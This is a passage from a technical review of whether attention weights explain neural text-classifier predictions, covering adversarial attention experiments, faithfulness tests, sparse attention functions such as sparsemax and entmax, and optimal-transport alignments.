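They dropped the last two datasets from their other tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens some of the evidence from Jain and Wallace, whose lowest correlations were on the sports posts, where learned attention adds only 0.008. Their highest was on diabetes, where it adds the most. But AG News doesn't fit this pattern, because its attention weights had correlations of 0.35 and 0.42 with gradients even though attention hardly helps there.

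The test also can't show whether a particular trained network relied on its attention weights. A network trained with equal weights can learn hidden states that suit them, so it may do well even if the original network would do badly with equal weights. If attention is unnecessary on some ordinary tasks, that is also a reason to be cautious about reading attention plots for those tasks, which was Jain and Wallace's concern.

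Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. On SST, the weights stayed much the same, so the adversarial weights there were unusual. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone produced quite different weights, so the adversarial ones were less remarkable.

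That second result doesn't clearly support attention as explanation. On their conference poster, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves list it as a possible weakness if trained models can vary in their attention weights while giving similar predictions. If the networks reached those predictions in different ways, each set of weights could accurately describe its own network. If not, the weights contain a lot of noise.

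### A trained adversary

To find out whether a real network could have very different weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one to imitate the predictions of the original while moving its weights away from the original's. For each text, its loss was

TVD(adversary's prediction, original prediction) − λ × KL(adversary's weights ‖ original weights)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the two sets of weights, and λ sets how much the adversary gains from increasing it. Unlike in the earlier search, a single set of parameters must produce the weights for every text.

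The adversaries mostly succeeded. On IMDB, one had an F1 of 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902, although its weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.615. On SST, the weights could move almost to the maximum JSD with little loss in performance. Performance was harder to preserve on Diabetes, where moving the weights by a JSD of 0.409 left F1 at 0.775, but moving them by 0.646 lowered it to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but considerably less so than the separate searches by Jain and Wallace suggested.

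They then tested whether the weights still pick out useful words. They took weights from one network, froze them, and trained a simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbours and adds up the results using those weights. The F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
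| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the original network were better than the ones the simple classifier learned, so they can't be arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute that exception partly to a handful of telltale words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The diabetes result is less clear than it looks, because the F1 of the adversary that supplied those weights had dropped to 0.690. IMDB is a cleaner case, since the adversary there was as accurate as the original.

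Attention weights that help a second, simpler classifier may still not explain how the original network made its prediction. The original recurrent network reads the whole text before it assigns weights, so the weights can encode its prediction. Suppose a review mentions a "good cast" and a "terrible script". If the network has already classified the review as negative from other clues and then puts its weight on "terrible", the simple classifier will get the right answer, but this doesn't show that the network relied on "terrible".

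The IMDB row also gives Jain and Wallace some support, because it shows that a network can match the original's accuracy while its attention weights are a worse guide than equal weights. The network's predictions alone would not reveal this problem. Developers can also deliberately train a model to display misleading attention weights, as Bibal and colleagues describe.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether attention weights identify informative positions, without using a second classifier. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, then grouped states of the same rank across the dataset. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With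 a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, groups with larger weights consistently tended to share more information with the output, and this remained true of networks trained as adversaries.

The correlation concerns whole groups, so it may not hold for a particular text. It also didn't hold when the weights were close together, so the order of weights in a dense, even row is especially unreliable. A hidden state can also contain information about the output that the readout doesn't use. Madsen and colleagues make this point about probes, small classifiers trained to detect information in hidden states, and it applies equally to mutual information.

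### Removing the positions with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard. They asked only whether attention identifies the important hidden states among those it receives, not whether it identifies the important words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the readout. Without rescaling, the attention output would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training.

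They first tested classifiers that attend over the sentences of a document, on three sets of reviews and one set of questions. For each document, they compared the effect of removing the sentence with the largest weight with that of removing another sentence at random. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Only removing the top sentence changed it in 8% to 12% of documents, and only removing the random one did in under 3%. The sentence with the largest weight therefore usually mattered more than a random one, but it rarely decided the prediction.

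Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition. If several sentences of a question are about sport, any one of them is enough to classify it. They were still surprised, because most of these documents had ten sentences or fewer. They also looked at changes in the class probabilities, a more sensitive measure than whether the predicted class changed. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing one often had almost the same effect as removing the other.

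They then removed items one at a time, in order of attention weight, in order of gradient, or at random, until the predicted class changed. The gradient is how much the probability of the predicted class rises when an item's weight rises. A ranking is a better guide to what the decision depends on if fewer removals are needed to change the class.

Suppose a review has three sentences with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The readout gives them scores of −0.5, 2 and −0.5, and classifies the review as positive if the weighted average is above zero. The average is 0.25, so the review is positive. Removing the first sentence, which has the largest weight, raises the average to 1, and the decision changes only if the second sentence is removed too. The gradient ranking puts the second sentence first because it has the highest score, and removing that sentence alone changes the decision.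 Attention weights can't identify it because they contain no information about the scores.

Serrano and Smith report that in 10 of 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than attention did for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better. The gradient ranking may also miss the smallest decisive set, so the comparison shows only that sets smaller than attention's often exist.

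Some decisive sets were too large to explain anything. Classifiers that attend directly over hundreds of words often kept their decision until nearly all the words were removed, particularly when they had a recurrent encoder. Decisions changed much earlier with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words, and earlier still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did at least as well as gradients. Jain and Wallace's results with averaging networks and Tutek and Šnajder's experiments support the same conclusion, that attention weights explain predictions better when the encoder doesn't spread evidence across the text.

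Researchers still use this removal test, but sometimes without comparing attention with other rankings, which made the original test demanding. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for irregular time series, masked the three variables with the most attention, and the mean squared error rose by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). Masking the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. But Serrano and Smith also found that items with large weights tended to matter more than others, and still judged attention a poor ranking because other rankings found smaller sets of items whose removal changed the model's decision.

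### Whether edited weights are a fair test

Ju and colleagues (2021), whom Bibal and colleagues quote, go further than Wiegreffe and Pinter. They write that a network with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model", and that the manipulation is therefore meaningless.

The two conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for a faithful attribution help show which parts of this objection are right. The conditions are agreement (the attribution predicts what the interventions do) and validity (training has prepared the model for the altered states). For edits inside a network, Madsen and colleagues suggest staying within the range of values the model produces in practice.

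Attention weights alone don't meet the agreement condition, because they aren't enough to predict the size of a change. If all the positions have similar readout scores, swapping a large weight with a small one hardly changes the total. Someone who treats the weights as shares of responsibility would wrongly expect a large change, but knowing the scores as well would let them predict it exactly. So the failure that Jain and Wallace found applies to weights read alone, which is how people usually read them.

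Shuffled and adversarial weights probably violate the validity condition. Shuffling keeps the individual weights that the network produced but moves them to positions where the network would not have put them. This objection is weaker for the classifiers in the 2019 studies than it would be for transformers, because the classifiers' readout is linear and can't respond erratically to an unfamiliar mixture of hidden states, as a stack of nonlinear layers might.

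The objection that altering attention puts the model in an unnatural state is weaker when the prediction doesn't change. An unnatural state could explain why a prediction collapses after a shuffle, but it doesn't easily explain why a prediction stays the same after a hundred random shuffles. The objection is stronger against an adversarial search, which looks specifically for states that preserve the prediction and, in a nonlinear network, might find ones that work only because they are unnatural.

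The experiments with fixed hidden states support only the claim that the readout would have given the same answer with very different weights. They don't show that the network could have produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary shows that a network can produce such weights, and it meets the validity condition because its weights and hidden states come from its own training. But it is a different network from the original, so it can't show that the original's weights were unfaithful. The adversary may have moved the evidence to different hidden states and then attended to those. In that case, its weights would correctly show which hidden states it used, but a plot of them would highlight the wrong words.

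Another objection would rule out all these tests. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), according to Bibal and colleagues, argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and the output from the rest of the model. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations. Their argument does rule out crediting the weights alone with the prediction, but researchers can still edit the weights, keep everything else fixed, and measure the effect.

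### What each side means by explanation

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Jain and Wallace want to know why a model made a prediction, and they treat an attention plot as a claim that the highlighted words were responsible. Under that definition, it matters whether other weights would have given the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers use weaker definitions of explanation. Rudin (2018), for instance, counts a plausible reconstruction of a decision as an explanation even if it isn't faithful. Several plausible reconstructions can coexist, so finding an alternative doesn't count against any of them. They should be judged by asking people, which neither study did. Wiegreffe and Pinter also cite a definition of transparency under which part of a model is transparent if it corresponds to something people can understand. They think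 attention partly qualifies because its weights are easy to understand.

On the stricter definition, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is then a well-defined requirement, and that their adversarial models should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they caution against a single answer for all cases and encourage researchers to test each task and model separately.

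Jacovi and Goldberg trace the remaining disagreement to two assumptions about reasoning. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions should have similar explanations, so two very different attention plots for the same prediction count against attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Under that assumption, training an adversary that makes the same predictions with different attention weights is enough to show that attention is not faithful. This assumption is hard to defend for neural networks, since the adversary may well have learned to reach the same predictions in a different way.

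Researchers who agree that explanations should be faithful still measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight criteria and sorts them into three groups. The first requires scores to track how much the output changes, as Jain and Wallace's comparison with leave-one-out did. The second requires the output to change when the top features are disturbed, which is closer to Serrano and Smith's test. The third requires either that the selected features support the prediction on their own or that disturbing the remaining features makes no difference. The paper argues that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation, so the choice between these criteria is substantive. An attention table can do well on one criterion and badly on another without either result being a mistake.

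Whether attention explains a prediction also depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention over a single text works much like a gate, and its weights don't explain the prediction. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, they found that altering the learned weights significantly lowered performance, and that the weights correlated with measures of importance. Swanson and colleagues cited the dispute in a paper about comparing texts, but Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Serrano and Smith, tested only single-text classification. Jain and Wallace included a two-sentence task, SNLI, and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.42 between weights and gradients, but they left out models that attend from each sentence to the other.

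### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether plausibility and faithfulness usually go together in language models. If they did, it would matter less which one a researcher tested. Earlier studies, as Dangal and Shakya note, mostly covered encoder models that classify text. *ICE* compared the highest-scoring 20% of tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat at preserving the prediction, so 50% is no better than chance.

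In their example, a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with an empty text it is 0.50. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. If they preserve more of the signal than 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

They compared each example's win rate on e-SNLI with the overlap between the chosen tokens and the words that people had marked as reasons for the answer. For attention, the correlation was 0.016 in GPT-2, 0.033 in DeepSeek-7B and 0.016 in Mistral-7B, and gradients also gave correlations close to zero. With at least 351 examples per comparison, the data are hard to reconcile with a correlation above about 0.15. By this measure, then, an attention table that highlights the words a person would choose is no more likely to be faithful than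 one that doesn't.

This may not generalise far. In a separate test with different prompts, GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI answers right, about what guessing among three labels would achieve, so there may have been little reasoning behind its predictions for its explanations to capture. Basu and Chakraborty also averaged attention over all layers and heads, which could hide heads whose weights are both plausible and faithful.

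The win rate can depend heavily on how the other tokens are removed. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Comparing with random sets corrects for some of the damage that an edit does to a text, because the random sets are edited the same way, but it evidently doesn't correct for all of it. A single win rate is therefore weak evidence that an attention table is faithful, and two win rates that agree across removal methods are much better evidence.

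## Sparse replacements for softmax

Nearly all the networks in that dispute used softmax, which gives every word some weight. Functions that can output exact zeros directly address Swanson and colleagues' first objection, because they give the reader a short list of words instead of a full table. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the words on that list explain the prediction any better.

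### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed the best-known replacement. Sparsemax treats a row of n scores as a point in n-dimensional space and returns the closest point that is a valid set of weights:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises ‖p − z‖², where every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

The scores of "thunder", "lightning" and "room" for the query "sunny" are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1. If negative weights were allowed, subtracting about 0.37 from each score would give the closest point, with weights of 0.83, 0.43 and −0.27. Since the weight for "room" is negative, the closest valid point sets it to zero.

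The solution always has the form

weightᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. Martins and Astudillo give a short procedure for finding it:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the kth score) is greater than the sum of the top k scores.
3. Subtract 1 from that sum and divide by k to get τ.

For "sunny", k = 2 passes the test because 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 is greater than 2.0, but k = 3 fails because 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 is less than 2.1. The threshold is therefore (2.0 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. For "outside", with scores of 0, 0 and 1, all the weight goes to "room". The table now has three nonzero entries instead of six.

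Sparsemax doesn't guarantee a sparse table, however. A row has no zeros if its lowest score is less than 1/n below the row's average, which is about 0.03 for an article of 31 sentences. A network can therefore produce dense attention by learning nearly equal scores, as Swanson and colleagues' attention baseline apparently did. They also tried sparsemax as a baseline for text matching.

Zero weights also affect training. A small change in the score of a position with zero weight doesn't change the model's output, so the network gets no signal from that text about whether it should have attended to that position.

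### Setting the degree of sparsity

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, called α-entmax:

weightᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and the weights approach those of softmax as α approaches 1. Any α above 1 can produce zeros, but the gaps between scores must be larger when α is lower. In the example, "room" gets a weight of zero only when α is above about 1.68.

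Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, introduced sparsegen, another way to control sparsity. Its simplest form divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so 1 − λ acts as a temperature. When λ is zero, this is the same as sparsemax. Values closer to 1 make the weights sparser, and negative values make them denser.

| Function | thunder | lightning | room |
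|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

Trained networks show much larger differences. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks to translate German into English and counted how many source tokens received non-zero weight for each translated token. The average was 24.25 with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax. Translation quality was highest with 1.5-entmax in all six language directions they tested, but they had also replaced the softmax that chooses the next word. When they varied only the attention, sparser weights improved the translations only very slightly, so attention wasn't the main source of the gain.

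Much current work on entmax is about speed. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) presents a faster way to compute it. *DashAttention* uses it to weight chunks of a long text, then skips the compute-heavy part of attention for every chunk with a weight of zero.

### What an exact zero guarantees

If "room" has a weight of zero, its value vector adds nothing to the attention output. Many tiny weights therefore can't add up to outweigh the few large ones that a reader sees. Deleting "room" also leaves the other weights unchanged, because the threshold depends only on the scores above it. Under softmax, deleting it would raise the weight of "thunder" from 0.50 to 0.60 and the weight of "lightning" from 0.33 to 0.40.

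If each hidden state depends on only one word, and the text affects the prediction only through attention, then deleting a word with zero weight doesn't change the prediction. This guarantee of faithfulness covers only deletion. Replacing that word with one that has a higher score could still change the prediction.

Most networks don't meet those two conditions, including the first to use sparsemax attention. Martins and Astudillo trained a recurrent network on sentence pairs from SNLI. Given one sentence about a boy riding a camel while talking on his phone and another about a boy riding an animal, the network gave non-zero weight only to "rides", "on" and "camel". They call such selections more interpretable, and their evidence is four examples of this kind.

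The selection looks sensible, but the words with zero weight may also have mattered a good deal to the prediction. The network starts reading the second sentence from the final hidden state of the first, which can carry information about every word in the first sentence. A version without attention used this hidden state and got 80.99% of the test answers right, compared with 82.08% for softmax attention and 82.20% for sparsemax.

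### Testing sparse attention against input importance

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse weights identify the words that influence a prediction. They used three datasets from Jain and Wallace's study: full film reviews (IMDb), film review sentences (SST) and posts on two topics (20News). On each, they trained a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention and a two-layer transformer with a single head per layer.

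They first measured how widely each hidden state draws on the input. Much like Brunner and colleagues, they used gradients to give each word a share of influence on the hidden state. The scores below are the entropy of those shares divided by its maximum, so 1 means all words have equal influence.

| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
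| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For an IMDb review of average length (179 tokens), a score of 0.72 is equivalent to about 42 tokens having equal influence. A single non-zero weight in such a network selects one hidden state but does not isolate one word.

The entropy fell slightly in five of the six comparisons, mostly by less than the spread between examples. This doesn't support Meister and colleagues' suggestion that sparse attention may increase mixing by leading the network to gather evidence in the few hidden states it can read. The figures are averages, however, so they could miss extra mixing at the few positions that receive attention.

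The second test measured how much each word influenced the prediction. If sparse attention concentrated this influence on a few words, the entropy of the influence should be low, but it stayed high in every setting. Meister and colleagues also varied λ in sparsegen and report that entropy rises as attention becomes sparser, but their table shows the opposite. The correlations between λ and entropy are −0.935, −0.675 and −0.866 for the recurrent networks and −0.830, −0.409 and −0.810 for the transformers. A larger λ means more sparsity, as they state, so these negative correlations mean that entropy falls.

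The published conference version has the same table and sentence. Either the signs in the table or the interpretation must be wrong. The sign of λ is easy to confuse, and one sentence in Laha and colleagues' paper swaps λ's two extremes. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is safest to draw no conclusion about the direction of the effect and rely only on the finding that entropy remained high.

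The third test repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison between attention weights and the importance of words. On IMDb, the correlation fell as λ rose. This result doesn't depend only on the sign of λ, because switching from softmax to sparsemax on IMDb also lowered three of the four correlations. The other datasets give a more mixed picture. Each cell below shows Kendall's τ with softmax and then with sparsemax:

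| Model and measure of importance | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, gradients | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Recurrent, leave-one-out | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Transformer, gradients | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

Sparsemax lowered seven of the twelve correlations and raised five, so the claim that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to the input holds more for IMDb than in general. But people who recommend sparse attention for interpretability would need a consistent improvement, and these results don't show one.

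Correlations with the importance of hidden states changed much more clearly, rising in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the recurrent networks, they rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. Part of this increase follows from the definition, since a hidden state with zero weight has no effect through the attention step. The transformers' leave-one-out correlations also rose, but only to 0.15–0.25. Sparse attention thus made the recurrent networks' weights an excellent guide to which hidden states they used, but little or no better as a guide to which words they used.

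### Explanation as communication

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. After a classifier makes a prediction, an explainer passes a few words from the text, without their order, to a "layperson", which is either a simple linear model or a human. The layperson tries to guess the classifier's prediction, and the explanation is rated by how often the guess is right.

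The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax attention. Treviso and Martins point out that success rates are comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, which rules out using them to compare the three kinds of attention. They therefore also report how often the linear model's guess matched the true label. These are the percentages when the explainer passed on a fixed number of top-ranked words, between 4 and 10 depending on the dataset:

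| Ranking of words | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (softmax classifier) | 79.24 | 83.93 | 94.86 | 62.86 | 69.40 |
| Softmax attention | 82.43 | 89.46 | 95.61 | 70.18 | 71.00 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 83.31 | 89.60 | 95.67 | 70.78 | 73.39 |
| Sparsemax attention | 81.93 | 89.57 | 94.48 | 70.99 | 74.76 |

Entmax beat softmax on all five datasets, but by less than a percentage point on four of them. Sparsemax beat softmax on three and lost on two. On every dataset except SNLI, softmax attention beat gradients by more than either form of sparse attention beat softmax.

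The benefit of sparsity mostly disappears when people do the guessing. Given five words from each film review, they recovered the model's prediction 89.25% of the time with softmax and 1.5-entmax, and 89.00% with sparsemax. Given four words from the first sentence of each SNLI pair, they recovered it 72.00% of the time with softmax, 70.00% with 1.5-entmax and 68.25% with sparsemax. Showing every word with a non-zero weight raised the SNLI figures to 75.25% for 1.5-entmax and 72.25% for sparsemax, but took an average of 12.9 and 8.0 words. Sparse attention does remove the need to choose how many words to show, since the non-zero weights determine the number.

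Treviso and Martins describe successful communication as a criterion of plausibility, and one of their experiments shows that an explainer outside the classifier can meet it without faithfully showing which words the classifier used. They trained the explainer together with the linear model so that the pair would communicate as well as possible. On film reviews, people recovered the classifier's prediction 96.75% of the time from an average of 2.7 words chosen by the explainer, better than with any form of attention. On SNLI, the linear model recovered 93.50% of the predictions but people only 58.00%, so the explainer and the linear model had probably learned associations that meant little to human readers.

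They also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because the mechanism that selects the words is part of the classifier. This is true of the hidden states it selects, but not necessarily of the words, because their classifiers, like those of Meister and colleagues, have recurrent encoders that mix information across words before the selection.

### Tasks where the relevant part is known

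In ordinary text, nobody knows for certain which words a prediction should depend on. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) avoided this problem by building a task, selective dependence classification, in which the answer is known. Each example has several segments. One, the foreground, determines the label, and the others are background. The training data give the label but not the position of the foreground.

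Pandey and colleagues' main dataset uses mosaics of nine small photographs. One photograph, the foreground, shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the mosaic is labeled with that category. The other eight come from seven other categories, such as cats and ships. A focus network scores each photograph separately, the scores become weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. The researchers count how often the foreground photograph gets the highest score.

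A network can do this task perfectly while focusing on the wrong segment. Suppose the focus network scores cars and planes above the background but birds below it. Whenever the average contains no car or plane, the second network can output "bird", even though the largest weight may be on a photograph of a cat. In a synthetic version with points on a plane instead of photographs, a trained network classified every example correctly this way but focused correctly on only about 67% of them. In another case, the second network was powerful enough to classify an even average of all the segments, so the focus network did not have to learn to pick out the relevant one.

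Pandey and colleagues compared several ways of making attention sparser. They averaged either the raw photographs or features that the focus network had computed from each one:

| Attention | Correct focus, raw photographs | Correct focus, features |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.77% | 86.21% |
| Softmax with an entropy penalty | 79.97% | 83.64% |
| Sparsemax | 91.43% | 85.54% |
| Spherical softmax | 91.07% | 91.34% |
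| Hard attention (one segment only) | 87.63% | 86.50% |

Accuracy was between 94% and 96% in every case except hard attention, where it was 92.13% for raw photographs and 74.45% for features. Sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 percentage points on raw photographs, but not when the network averaged features, a setup closer to that of practical models. On the synthetic data, it made less than a percentage point of difference either way.

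Pandey and colleagues conclude that methods that encourage sparsity improve interpretability, but in their results sparsity itself doesn't seem to be the cause. On raw photographs, the entropy penalty cut the average number with a weight above 0.01 from 4.2 to 3.5, yet the focus barely changed. Spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squares, had the best focus on features, although it left as many photographs active as ordinary softmax did, about 4.7. The improvement seems to come from how the choice of function affects the scores that the network learns.

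### Why the studies disagree

The same network could do well in one of the three studies' tests and badly in another's. A recurrent classifier might use many clues to label a film review negative but put all its attention on "terrible". Someone who sees only "terrible" will guess the prediction, so the network does well in Treviso and Martins' game. Deleting "terrible" may shift the attention to "dull" without changing the prediction, so "terrible" has little measured importance and the network does badly in Meister and colleagues' test. Sparser attention would sharpen this contrast by leaving "terrible" as the only word on the list.

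The tasks also differ in how concentrated the evidence is. In the mosaics, each segment has its own vector and exactly one segment matters, so the ideal attention is sparse and the position it selects identifies the evidence. In a film review, the evidence is spread over many words, and the encoder spreads it further across the hidden states. Sparsemax can then select one of many adequate hidden states, and there is no reason to expect the word at that position to be especially important.

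Meister and colleagues' criterion is the closest of the three to faithfulness, because only it compares the weights with each word's effect on that particular network's prediction. Gradients and leave-one-out are imperfect measures of this effect, and their results vary between datasets, but neither of the favourable studies made this comparison. Correct focus comes closer to faithfulness when nearly all the weight is on the foreground, because the second network then receives little else.

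Tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fit the view that how much zeros in attention help depends on the task. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) applies entmax to CLIP's last layer to label the regions of a picture. Entmax did better than the original softmax attention, which was noisy. Lowering the temperature helped less, and randomly removing the same number of links did not help. So the benefit came from which links entmax removed, at least for labelling regions, where a person can check whether a patch belongs to the right object.

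*ASMIL* (2026) classifies microscope slides of tissue that may contain several related tumour areas. Entmax was less accurate than the paper's own attention function at every setting of α, and the paper argues that attention should not become too concentrated when several areas are relevant. It measured accuracy rather than explanation, but an attention map that marks one tumour and gives another a weight of zero could also mislead a pathologist, even if the diagnosis is correct.

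Researchers have also added sparsity to pretrained language models through further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, credits this approach with making attention patterns interpretable. However, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which presents one such method, warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour.

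## Sparse alignments from optimal transport

Sparsemax can produce exact zeros, but it handles each row of the table separately and doesn't limit the total number of links. Swanson and colleagues instead choose all the links in a table together, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between two sets of places with the least total effort. Gaspard Monge posed the field's original problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich generalised it in 1942.

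### Transport plans

Think of each sentence in one document as a pile of sand and each sentence in the other as a hole. The piles and the holes have the same total volume, 1. A transport problem has two inputs:

- The marginals are the sizes of the piles and holes. With n piles and m holes, the usual choice is 1/n for each pile and 1/m for each hole.
- The cost matrix C gives the price of moving one unit of sand from each pile to each hole. Swanson and colleagues mostly use the cosine distance between two sentence vectors, so it is cheap to connect similar sentences.

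A transport plan P is an n × m table of the amounts moved. Its rows must add up to the sizes of the piles and its columns to the sizes of the holes. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost,

⟨C, P⟩ = the sum of Cᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ over all pairs

and it serves as the alignment. Here is an example with three sentences in each document:

| Sentence | Costs | Softmax of the negative costs | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
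| First | 1, 4, 5 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1, 6 | 0.118, 0.876, 0.006 | 0, 1/3, 0 |
| Third | 5, 3, 2 | 0.035, 0.259, 0.705 | 0, 0, 1/3 |

The optimal plan uses only the diagonal and has a cost of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33. The one-to-one matching with the next lowest cost swaps the partners of the first two sentences, for a cost of (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3. Softmax also puts the most weight on the diagonal, but all nine of its entries are positive.

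The two methods can also give the most weight to different links. Transport limits how much weight each sentence can receive, so it doesn't always link a sentence to its best match. If the second row of costs were 2, 3, 6, softmax would give the first column the largest weight in both of the first two rows. Transport would still choose the diagonal, at a cost of 2, because matching the second sentence to its lowest-cost partner would raise the cost to 2.67.

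### Why the optimal plan has few links

If we draw a link between every two sentences that exchange sand, any plan with at least n + m links contains a loop, because there are only n + m sentences. We can add a little sand to every second link in the loop and take the same amount from the others without changing the row and column totals. The cost changes at a constant rate as we do this, so either this change or its reverse doesn't raise the cost. We can continue in that direction until a link runs out of sand, which breaks the loop. If we start from an optimal plan and repeat this, we end with an optimal plan that has no loops, and so has at most n + m − 1 links. A table of 30 by 20 sentences then has at most 49 non-zero entries out of 600.

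If both documents have n sentences of equal weight, a transport plan without loops matches their sentences one to one. With no loops, some sentence must have only one link, which carries that sentence's full weight, 1/n. This is also the full weight of the sentence at the other end, so that sentence has no other links. The same argument applies to the remaining sentences.

These limits hold for extreme solutions, plans that are not mixtures of other valid plans. When several plans tie for the lowest cost, a mixture of them is also optimal and can be dense. If all the costs are equal, for instance, every plan has the same total cost, including the one that spreads the sand evenly over the whole table. Swanson and colleagues prove that adding a tiny random amount to each cost breaks such ties with probability 1, but report that they nearly always got a sparse plan without this step.

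Near-ties in cost cause a different problem. *ColNanoVDR* (2026), which uses transport to train a document search model, warns that a small change in the vectors can make the exact optimal plan jump from one alignment to another. If the cost matrix has 1 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 1.01 in its second, the cheapest matching is off the diagonal. Lowering 1.01 to 0.99 moves both links onto the diagonal, although the total cost only falls from 2 to 1.99. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability requirement, which Swanson and colleagues replaced with sparsity, was meant to rule out jumps like this.

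### The Sinkhorn algorithm

These jumps also make the exact plan hard to train through. In 2013, Marco Cuturi proposed a smoother problem, which subtracts a reward for spreading the sand out:

minimise ⟨C, P⟩ − ε × (entropy of P)

The solution always has the form Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ × exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) × vⱼ, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors u and v by repeated rescaling:

1. Compute exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) for every pair.
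2. Multiply each row by whatever factor gives it the right total.
3. Do the same for each column, which slightly spoils the row totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are right.

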